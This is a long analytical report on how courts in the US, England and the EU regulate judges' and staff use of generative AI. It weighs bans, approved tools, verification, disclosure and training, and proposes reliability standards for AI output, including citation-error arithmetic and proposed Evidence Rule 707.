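Many courts now regulate how their own judges and staff use AI. These rules are separate from the ones for lawyers and harder to enforce, because outsiders rarely see how a judge prepared a ruling. There are five main kinds: bans on any use, bans on particular tasks, lists of approved tools, duties to check the output, and duties to disclose or record use. Courts often combine several in one document.

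### Bans on any use and bans on deciding

The strictest rules come from individual judges' chambers. Judge Neals in New Jersey, whose intern had used ChatGPT for an opinion with false quotations, now has a written policy against generative AI in legal research and drafting, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Such a ban binds only that judge's staff and lasts only as long as the judge keeps it. The judge also decides how to punish violations, and can dismiss a clerk or end an internship.

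About a fifth of the federal judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues formally prohibited AI in their chambers. Bans may be more common in state and local courts. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* cites a survey of 443 judges and court professionals in which 70% said their court prohibited AI tools. The share of courts with a ban may differ, since several respondents may work in the same court.

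Other courts forbid only the use of AI to decide cases. In July 2025 the District of Columbia's courts adopted a policy stating that users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool" (quoted in D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*). The judiciary of England and Wales adopted a broader rule in October 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI there may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

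The broader wording matters in a case like the one in Esquel, where the judge may have chosen the result himself and had a chatbot write the reasons. He could argue that he had not delegated the decision, but he would find it much harder to argue that the chatbot had not displaced his reasoning. Under either wording, a breach is seldom visible in the finished ruling.

### Approved tools in New York and England

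New York's state courts have one of the more detailed AI policies. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in October 2025 and binds every judge and employee. It covers anything they do on a court device and any court work they do on their own devices. They may use only the generative AI products on an official list, and only after taking a training course.

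The list includes both Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which runs privately within the court system, and the free version of ChatGPT, which does not. A clerk may upload a brief to Copilot Chat to summarize it, but not to ChatGPT, even if anyone can read the brief at the courthouse, because a judge might later seal the case and the court could not retrieve text already uploaded to a public chatbot. Party names and docket numbers may not be entered into ChatGPT either. ChatGPT is therefore approved for little more than work unrelated to any case, such as writing a job description.

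Under the New York court system's AI policy, approval means that a product is technically safe to use, but it is little evidence that the product's answers are right. The policy warns that general-purpose programs, including private ones, are unsuitable for legal research and writing. Wang (2025), in *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, reports that judges and supervisors may also forbid their staff to use an approved product for a particular task.

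Security also played a large part when New York tested AI research tools. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes trials of four products in the summer of 2024 with nearly 100 judges, court lawyers and librarians. Most participants supported buying the Lexis and Westlaw products because they thought the time saved on preliminary research would probably outweigh the time spent correcting errors. The Lexis product then passed a security review, but the Westlaw product failed because it did not run on a secure government network. The trials collected users' opinions, which are weaker evidence of time saved than timing their work would have been.

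The same report warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a narrow administrative task is gradually used for decisions that nobody has tested it for. A list of approved products cannot prevent this, because a clerk may start by asking Copilot Chat to shorten a memo and end by asking the same program which side has the better argument.

England and Wales have moved towards approved tools more recently. The current guidance for judges dates from October 2025, and much of it concerns public chatbots. Under it, judges should enter only information that is already public and turn off the chat history where they can. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, leaves that guidance in place but is stricter. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports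 that judges may now use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled.

The two documents are somewhat inconsistent, since advice on using public chatbots safely has little purpose if judges may not use them. The position statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose the tools, so the judiciary may still have to tell ordinary judges how to read the two together. Disabling web access protects confidential material, but a program that cannot search has only its training and the documents the judge supplies. Such a program is better suited to summaries and chronologies, which the judiciary has tested in pilots, than to legal research, and the guidance already advises against using AI for research and legal analysis.

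### Checking the output

Almost every policy that permits AI also tells users to check its output. The most widely applicable American example is the interim guidance that the federal judiciary sent to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The judiciary did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when they use AI on novel legal questions. Users should review and independently verify everything AI generates, and both they and whoever approved the use are accountable for the result. The guidance also encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

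These are recommendations, and the letter mentions no penalty for ignoring them. They also came too late to affect the two federal rulings that prompted Grassley's questions.

New York makes the same advice mandatory. Users must thoroughly review AI-generated content and make sure it is accurate and free of unfair bias. They must compare a summary with the original if other court staff will rely on it or the public will see it. In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary goes further and tells judges they must always read the underlying documents. This is the safest rule for summaries, because a reader cannot tell from a summary what it omits. But judges who follow it lose much of the time a summary could save, and the summary is then useful mainly as a guide to the file or a reminder of its contents.

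Some judges have written more practical instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, lets his staff use AI if they clear each new tool with him, run the output through Microsoft Word's editing features and check it in Westlaw or Lexis. These instructions are easier to follow than a general duty to verify, but the checks would not reveal that a draft cites a witness who never testified.

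### Which rules are still in force

The federal judiciary called its guidance temporary and promised something more permanent, but had not issued it by late September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, reports that the judiciary's 24-member AI task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance. The task force's chair, appeals judge Sidney Thomas, expected more proposals within a year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body.

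Officials are close to shelving a separate effort to write AI rules for litigation, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. Even if adopted, rules such as proposed evidence rule 707 would govern what parties may present in court, not how judges write their rulings.

For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on judges' use of AI, Rodriguez told Law360 in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). California has also left the details to individual courts. In 2025 its Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, directed the 58 superior courts to adopt policies on generative AI for their judges and staff, so the policies may differ from county to county.

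New York's policy is also called interim, but *AI and the Courts*, a 2026 article from the New York State Bar Association, still describes it as the statewide minimum. England's judiciary first issued its guidance in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. The October 2026 position statement refers to the latest version as current.

### What happens after a breach

Most of these texts are much clearer about what judges and staff should do than about what happens if they don't. New York's policy contains no penalties of its own and relies on the existing conduct rules for judges, court employees and lawyers, which a judge would already violate by letting a program decide a case. South Carolina's interim policy binds everyone from the justices to unpaid interns, and violating it carries disciplinary consequences, according to a list of court rules attached to New York's annual report. The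 English guidance holds judges personally responsible but names no penalty.

Courts also have to discover a breach before they can discipline anyone for it. When New York announced its policy, the court system did not immediately answer Reuters' question about how it would monitor compliance, according to PYMNTS. In its report that December, the advisory committee listed monitoring as a matter to consider in the coming year. Without monitoring, a court is likely to learn of a breach only when a false quotation or a stray line from a chatbot gets into a ruling. A small number of known violations is therefore poor evidence that staff follow the rules.

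### The case for a ban

The most straightforward reason to ban AI from chambers is confidentiality. Court files contain medical records, trade secrets and the names of children, and the English guidance tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". A judge's questions could also reveal which way the judge is leaning before the ruling. But this argument applies only to some tools. A private program that does not train on what users enter removes most of the risk, provided that someone examines it first. The failed Westlaw review in New York shows why that examination is necessary.

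Supporters of a ban also argue that it would reduce errors because it takes less attention to follow than a duty to verify, which depends on tired people checking carefully every time. Both federal chambers that issued faulty rulings had review steps that someone skipped. Yet an earlier ban had not stopped Neals's intern, and even if a ban removes one source of error, chambers still have to check the citations in lawyers' proposed orders.

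Concerns about public trust are harder to address with better software. In a Senate speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that senators approve people, not programs, to do a judge's work. A losing party may reasonably want to know that a person weighed the case. But Grassley accepted that AI may have some role in preliminary legal research, and a ban on delegating decisions and reasoning to AI would meet his objection. A total ban would do more for public trust only if the public distrusted any use of AI, including transcription.

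### The case against a ban

Opponents argue that a ban leads people to hide their use of AI. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Government that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may see no reason to question using it. A judge who knows that a clerk used a chatbot can ask which paragraphs came from it and check those most carefully, but has no reason to look harder if the clerk hides it. The evidence for this objection is thin, since nobody has compared hidden use in chambers with and without bans, and judges could at least tell the students Goddard describes about a clear ban on their first day. The objection is still serious because one hidden draft can do more harm than several disclosed ones.

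The benefits lost to a ban depend on how broad it is. Rodriguez timed himself writing a 130-page order with findings of fact and conclusions of law. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft the findings from public court documents. He estimated that the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. This is one judge's estimate from one case. He also knew the case thoroughly when he read the AI draft, so he could check it faster than a judge new to the evidence. A realistic test would use a new case and count the hours spent checking.

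Other benefits are easier to accept because they come from tasks that don't resemble judging. People without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the federal Ninth Circuit last year, often in handwriting, and Thomas said that the court had used AI to turn handwritten papers into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check filings against their formatting and procedural rules, so that clerks can ask for corrected versions. A ban limited to research and drafting would still allow these tools, but a ban on all AI in the courthouse would make it harder for people without lawyers to be heard.

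The last objection is that Westlaw, Lexis and ordinary word processors now contain AI, so a clerk may use it without noticing. New York's advisory committee rejected a ban on AI in lawyers' filings partly for this reason. One solution is to exempt the standard tools. A federal court in western North Carolina has required lawyers to certify that they used no AI for research except what is built into databases such as Westlaw and Lexis. The exemption makes the rule workable, but the exempted tools can still misdescribe a case. A judge who adopts such an exemption should require the tools' answers to be checked like any other draft.

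The case for a narrow ban is therefore stronger. A rule that keeps case material out of public chatbots and forbids any program to choose the outcome or the reasons addresses concerns about secrecy and trust while still allowing harmless uses. A wider ban makes most sense in a small chambers with inexperienced interns and no second reader, where a duty to verify would not be met in practice.

### Should judges say that they used AI?

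Courts differ most over disclosure. Colombia's Constitutional Court faulted Judge Padilla on transparency even though he had printed ChatGPT's answers in his judgment. The US federal guidance recommends only that users consider whether and to whom to disclose their use, and whether disclosure would be consistent with confidentiality and their other obligations. Under the English guidance, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment.

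The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot challenge what they do not know about. If they learn that a chatbot summarised the testimony, they can compare the summary with the transcript and tell an appeal court what it missed. Grassley added that judges should hold themselves to the standard they set for litigants. He praised a New York federal judge, John Cronan, for making lawyers disclose any AI use and certify that they had personally checked the filing. In England, an advisory body, the Civil Justice Council, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

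The comparison with witnesses is imperfect. A witness statement is valuable because it is the witness's own recollection, and a chatbot that improves the wording may change what the witness seems to remember. A judgment contains reasons that readers can test for themselves. But when a judge decides whom to believe, the parties depend on the judge's own impression of the evidence, so the argument for telling them about a chatbot's part in the decision is much stronger.

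Lawyers are a closer comparison, and courts disagree about them too. Since 1 June 2026, New York has let lawyers use AI in their filings without disclosing it if they review the text carefully (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). The advisory committee had reasoned that once a lawyer has checked a paper properly, there is no reason to say how it was drafted. This reasoning works for false citations, where the check removes the harm, but it does not address delegation, because a judge could verify every sentence of a machine's reasoning and still never have formed a view. Judges, unlike lawyers, also have no opponent who reads the draft before it takes effect.

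Opponents of disclosure rely on the secrecy of deliberation. They argue that judges need to try out arguments they may abandon, and that having to disclose what they asked a chatbot would discourage them from exploring the weak points of their own position. Appeal judges do not publish their first drafts, and courts do not reveal which paragraphs a law clerk wrote, so opponents see no reason for judges to reveal which ones came from a program.

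Disclosure need not include the questions a judge asked the tool, which partly answers the concern that it would expose the judge's thinking. For example, a statement that the judge used a named tool to build the chronology reveals nothing about which side the judge favoured at the time. A stronger objection is that courts don't tell the parties how much a clerk contributed. But the parties know roughly what a clerk does, whereas a chatbot might have seen the full file or only two pages of it. As tools and habits become standard across a court, it could publish a description of how its judges ordinarily use AI, so that the parties would know this without a notice in every ruling.

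Labels also have drawbacks. A losing party may appeal because of the label alone, and judges who expect that will be tempted to leave it out. A federal judge in Chicago who requires disclosure from lawyers has tried to avoid a similar problem. In his order, he explains that disclosure helps the court confirm the accuracy of legal research but is not meant to bring closer scrutiny of the brief. However, confirming the research seems to require some closer scrutiny.

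A workable compromise would base disclosure on the task. A judge would disclose AI use in the judgment if the program had summarised evidence or drafted reasons, but not if it had only transcribed speech or checked spelling. For research and other work in between, chambers could keep an internal record of the tool, the task and the person who checked the output. An appeal court could ask for that record if a ruling contained an unexplained error. The record would have helped the judges in Esquel, who had to infer how AI was used from one leftover line. Such records would still depend on honest entries unless the software made them automatically.

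### Training

A rule that requires verification assumes that people know what to look for. New York makes training a condition of access, and its committee chose two videos for the introductory course. The policy's wording clearly makes this a state mandate, but a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judiciaries, told Law360 in June 2026 that the center knew of no state system that specifically required AI training for judges. He may have missed New York's policy or meant more specialised training.

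Elsewhere, training and guidance vary by court. New Jersey's state courts have built their own AI system and offer judges training in it, while the court for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had not begun to offer guidance. California's Judicial Council does not train judges in AI, but the courts in Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties have made training compulsory. Los Angeles runs a training programme, but its court rules do not require it. Rodriguez called courts "woefully deficient" in vetting tools and teaching judges to use them. He and two other judges founded a group at the start of 2026 that offers training and discussion, and about 350 judges had joined by June.

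Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 61.1% of the federal judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey had not been offered AI training by their court or were unsure whether they had. Of those who were offered it, 73.8% attended, so about 29% of the judges who answered had received such training (38.9% × 73.8%). That is less than half the share who had used an AI tool in their work. The high attendance suggests that the main problem is too few courses, although judges who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in such courses than other judges.

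Attendance at training does not show that it changes behaviour. The Pakistani trial is better evidence, since judges who received specific training used the chatbot more overall but less for open-ended legal questions. Two introductory videos are much lighter training, and a judge can watch both without ever trying to find a false quotation. A more useful exercise would give judges and clerks a draft with planted errors, including a wrong party and a real case that does not support the sentence citing it, and count how many they find. This would show courts whether the human check on which nearly all these rules depend works.

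## How reliable AI output must be before it enters a binding decision

Most court rules on AI depend on a person checking the output, but few specify how good the output must be for that check to be enough. A reliability standard is a test that AI output must pass before anyone may use it for a given task. The harm a program does depends on how often it is wrong, how bad its errors are, how easily people notice them, whether they repeat across cases, and whether the person harmed can contest them. A rule approving any program that is right 95% of the time would be simple to apply, but it would account only for the first of these factors.

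### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a court tests two programs that summarise case files. Program A gets 10 summaries in 100 wrong, always by misstating a filing date, and the parties notice nine of the ten mistakes. Program B gets only 2 in 100 wrong, always by leaving out evidence in the defendant's favour, and someone notices one omission in four. Program B is 98% accurate and program A only 90%. But for every 100 cases, program A leaves one wrong date in place, while program B leaves 1.5 omissions that could each change a verdict. A rough measure for each kind of error is:

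remaining harm per case = error rate × share of errors nobody notices × harm done by each

A program's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are concentrated in one group of people. A program that reads 99% of files correctly could still misread the file of every defendant with a foreign criminal record, if such defendants make up 1% of the caseload. Every court that used the program would repeat the mistake.

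Whether a person harmed by an error can contest it depends on who sees the error and when. A party who receives a draft chronology before the hearing can correct a wrong date with one email, but a party who first sees the mistake in the ruling has to appeal. People harmed by a badly drafted statute usually have an even harder time contesting the error.

### The arithmetic of checking

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole document. If a draft has *n* citations, each false with probability *e*, and checking catches a share *c* of the false ones, then:

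chance of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

The table applies this to a draft with 20 citations, each false with probability 2%.

| False citations that checking catches | Chance that a given citation is still false | Drafts with at least one false citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 33% |
| Half | 1% | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 4% |
| 97.5% | 0.05% | 1% |

Longer rulings fare worse. With 60 citations and no checking, 70% of drafts would contain a false one.

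A citation checker may realistically catch half of the false citations, since it finds invented cases but not real cases that don't support the sentence citing them. If the false citations divide evenly between the two kinds, 18% of drafts still contain an error after the check. Catching the rest requires reading every cited passage, which takes more than three hours at ten minutes per citation and may use up most of the time the draft saved.

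The table also assumes that errors are independent, so one false citation makes another no more likely. Real errors probably cluster. A model asked about an obscure area of law tends to get several citations wrong, and a chatbot that invents a case early in a draft may build later paragraphs on it. Suppose errors occur in only one draft in ten, but each citation in such a draft has a 20% chance of being false. The average error rate is still 2%, yet only about 10% of drafts contain a false citation, and those drafts contain four on average. Finding one false citation is then a strong reason to check the whole draft again.

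Two readers may also miss the same errors, which makes the second check less useful. If each reader independently catches half the false citations, together they catch three-quarters, and 9.5% of drafts still contain an error. If the second reader misses exactly the ones the first missed, perhaps because both trust a well-known case name, 18% of drafts still contain an error, the same as after one reader.

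A more accurate tool can make final rulings worse, because readers who have found nothing wrong in a hundred citations may stop looking closely. If a new tool cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, but its users grow overconfident and catch half the errors instead of nine in ten, the share of drafts that still contain a false citation after review rises from 4% to 9.5%. A court therefore needs to measure the tool and its readers together, which it could do in a training exercise with planted errors.

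### What the tests measure

Stanford studies in 2024 gave the first widely cited error rates for language models on legal questions. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion. The rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues then tested products that search a legal database before answering, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited sources that did not support it. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, and GPT-4 without a search on 43%. These rates are probably higher than those for routine research, because some of the questions contained false premises or concerned recently changed law. The companies have also replaced the versions tested.

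In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combined accuracy, the quality of sources and whether a lawyer could pass the answer on to a client, so a score of 78% does not mean that 22% of answers were false. The comparison did not include the LexisNexis or Westlaw products.

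The 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues and by Verma suggest that models still struggle both to recall the right case and to check a citation. The best settings in Verma's test missed roughly a third of wrong page numbers. If a model that missed a third of all errors were the only checker of the 20-citation draft, one draft in eight would still contain a false citation. The tests set different tasks and counted errors differently, so their results can't be combined to show a trend.

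Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures something else, which is how often a model guesses when it does not know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", but it does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. It covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The share of all answers that are wrong is:

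wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to 23.6% of all questions. A model that answers only 40% correctly but guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%. The first model gives more correct answers, but a judge who cannot check every answer would be safer with the second, because wrong answers are harder to spot than missing ones. These rates do not measure legal reasoning or how well a model reads a case file, so a court could use them to choose between models but not to predict how many errors a draft judgment will contain.

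### Four candidate standards

One standard would allow AI output into a binding decision if it is as good as a competent clerk's work. This standard doesn't require perfection, which human drafts never reach, and the Vals AI result suggests that some products may already meet it for research questions. But nobody has measured how often clerks' drafts contain errors, so there is no agreed error rate to compare AI output with. A program that matches clerks on average can also do more harm than they do if many courts use it, because the same mistakes can then affect decisions in all those courts.

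Another standard would require a program to link every statement in its output to a page of the record or a passage of law. This would make errors much easier to find, though no less common, and the parties could contest the links. Someone would still have to check the links, which would not reveal facts the program left out.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already sets a reliability standard for expert witnesses in American federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges may ask whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs.

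The last candidate standard requires more evidence of reliability as the stakes rise. A program could format a hearing list with little testing but would need much stronger evidence before helping to set a prison term. The principle seems sound but is difficult to apply, because the stakes depend on the case as well as the task. Even a routine task such as listing filing dates can decide whether a claim is too late. American rulemakers have tried to extend the test for expert evidence to AI, while the European Union has passed legislation that sets requirements according to the stakes.

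### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when nobody with expertise testifies. For example, a technician could run a facial recognition program and tell the jury the result without knowing how the program works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, which says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

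The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. According to Law360, the published text covered "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert and would have fallen under Rule 702 as witness testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The text exempted basic scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

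In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, writes that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was not yet a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it.

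In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low rate of error. The draft's explanatory note suggests what a judge should look at:

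- whether the training data represent the kind of people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it and the opponent can get access to it;
- whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, though studies showing a low error rate can justify admitting it. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

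The committee did not send this draft out for comment because it first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and help decide whether the courts need a rule at all. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules, also took no action on the draft in June. The rules that the judiciary published for comment in August 2026 included changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*. The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October. Its purpose, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, is to decide whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to make it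 workable.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away at the earliest, and officials may shelve the effort before then. Bellin writes in the abstract that the proposal did not survive its comment period, which is true of the original wording, but the committee kept the revised draft for further study.

Bellin would instead treat what an AI system "told" a witness as hearsay. Hearsay rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, with exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust, such as routine business records. The committee thought these rules probably would not help, because they deal with unreliable statements by making the speaker available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach relies more on the exceptions, which judges already use to decide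 which statements to admit, than on cross-examination. Courts could also use it without first agreeing on a technical definition of reliability. But judges would have to decide which existing exception a chatbot's answer resembles, and none was written for programs that predict text.

### A stricter test for the parties than for the judge

Under the revised Rule 707, a party offering a program's comparison of two works of art as evidence would have to notify the other side, usually hire an expert, and persuade the judge that the program was reliable. The same judge could ask a chatbot to summarise three days of testimony about those works and rely on the summary in the judgment. Rule 707 would not apply, because nobody offered the summary as evidence. The federal judiciary's guidance for judges, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes it, only recommends that they verify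 the output and consider whether to disclose it.

Part of this difference is justified. Judges have always researched the law without treating the books they read as evidence, and the parties can find legal mistakes in the judgment and challenge them. Evidence rules also protect jurors, who may never have seen such a program and do not give reasons for their verdicts. American rules of judicial conduct already forbid judges to investigate facts independently, so a judge who asked a chatbot whether two photographs showed the same man would probably be breaking a rule.

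The justification fails for summaries of the evidence. A judge who has a program condense trial testimony is not investigating anything new, yet a bad summary can mislead the judge as badly as a bad expert can mislead a jury. An expert, however, has to defend the work. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. His use of ChatGPT came out at trial, but a clerk who prepares a memo the same way never testifies.

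Holding a Rule 707 hearing every time a judge used a program would be unworkable, and the judge would be ruling on his or her own tool. But most of the questions in the draft note concern the system rather than the case, so a court administration could answer them once for each product it approves. It could have outsiders test the product on closed case files, publish the error rates for each task, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model. Parties could use the published results only if they knew that the judge had used the program, so disclosure would still matter.

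### Courts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by intended use, and its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, to research and interpret facts and the law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The list therefore covers a tool that finds precedents for judges or proposes how a rule applies, but not a purely administrative aid, such as a program that removes names from published rulings. A listed system is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished.

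The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document how the system works, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions, but the Act sets no percentage. A court that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it, keep its logs, and assign trained people to oversee it. People whom a decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act comes closer than any American rule to covering all the parts of reliability, including the chance to contest an error.

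These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new schedule the most important change in practical terms.

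The Act also has a gap for ordinary chatbots. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer gives it, and developers do not market general chatbots as aids to judges. Anyone who changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, but it is far from obvious that a judge who types one question into ChatGPT has done this. A research tool built for courts may therefore have to meet demanding requirements, while a judge can consult a less suitable program that meets none of them.

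Legislative drafting is not on the high-risk list. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, but not votes in a parliament. A program that drafts a definition for a statute would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, although the definition could affect far more people than a court judgment.

### A procedural summary

Listing what each party filed and when is the easiest task for all four standards. A court can compare a program with competent clerks by giving both the same files and counting the mistakes. Requiring a link for each statement works especially well, because each entry can carry its docket number. Docket numbers run in sequence, so an omitted filing shows up as a missing number, unlike an omission from a summary of testimony. Testing the program once on closed files would answer most of the questions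 judges ask about expert methods.

An error in an AI-generated list of case dates usually matters little, but if the defendant argues that the claim was late, one date may decide the case. A sensible rule would let the judge rely on the list for the history of the case after a quick look, but require someone to check any date that starts or ends a time limit against the original document. The reliability required would then depend on how the judge will use the date rather than on the kind of document the program produced.

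### A sentencing draft

A draft that proposes four years in prison is much harder to test. Comparing it with a clerk's draft shows whether the two agree but not whether either is right, because there is no established correct sentence to check them against. Linking each statement to its source works for facts such as the defendant's previous convictions and the victim's injuries, but the proposed four years has no source to link to. The judge could confirm every linked fact and still have anchored on a figure the program produced for reasons nobody can identify.

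The test for expert evidence gives the clearest answer. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges should usually exclude the output of a system nobody can explain, unless validation shows a low error rate. Validation requires a known right answer, which sentencing seldom has. Researchers could check whether a program predicts the sentences other judges impose, but even a perfect predictor would reproduce those judges' shared mistakes. A prison term proposed by a program would therefore fail if a party had to prove its reliability this way.

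A defendant may serve months of a wrong sentence before an appeal court corrects it, and no later ruling can give that time back. The program should therefore leave the length of the sentence blank, as with damages. Only the draft's account of the facts can meet a reliability standard, if each statement has a link and the defence can check it before the hearing. If a court wants comparable sentences, a search that lists every matching past case is better than a single recommended figure, because both sides can dispute which cases are comparable.

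### A statutory definition

A definition in a bill is accurate if it matches the sponsor's intended policy, which the sponsor may never have written down. A general test of the model cannot measure that. The comparison with a competent clerk is also hard to apply here, because the closest human equivalent is legislative counsel, who question the sponsor as well as draft the text. A program that wrote equally polished text without questioning the sponsor would not match their work.

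Traceability becomes useful if the sponsor first writes down the policy. Each element of the definition should then be traceable to a line in the written policy or to an existing statute. The expert test helps less because, although it would show whether a drafting program had performed well on earlier bills, no court would apply it to a new bill.

A suitable test of an AI-drafted definition would happen before the vote, because the stakes are high and a mistake is hard to undo. The sponsor could list twenty people, places or situations and mark which ones the law should cover, without showing the list to the program that drafts the text. Legislative counsel would then apply the definition to all twenty and send it back if any result was wrong. The standard can be this strict because the sponsor and the lawyers can look at every mismatch. The list will miss any case that nobody thought of,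 so a committee could publish it with the bill and invite people outside the legislature to add cases.
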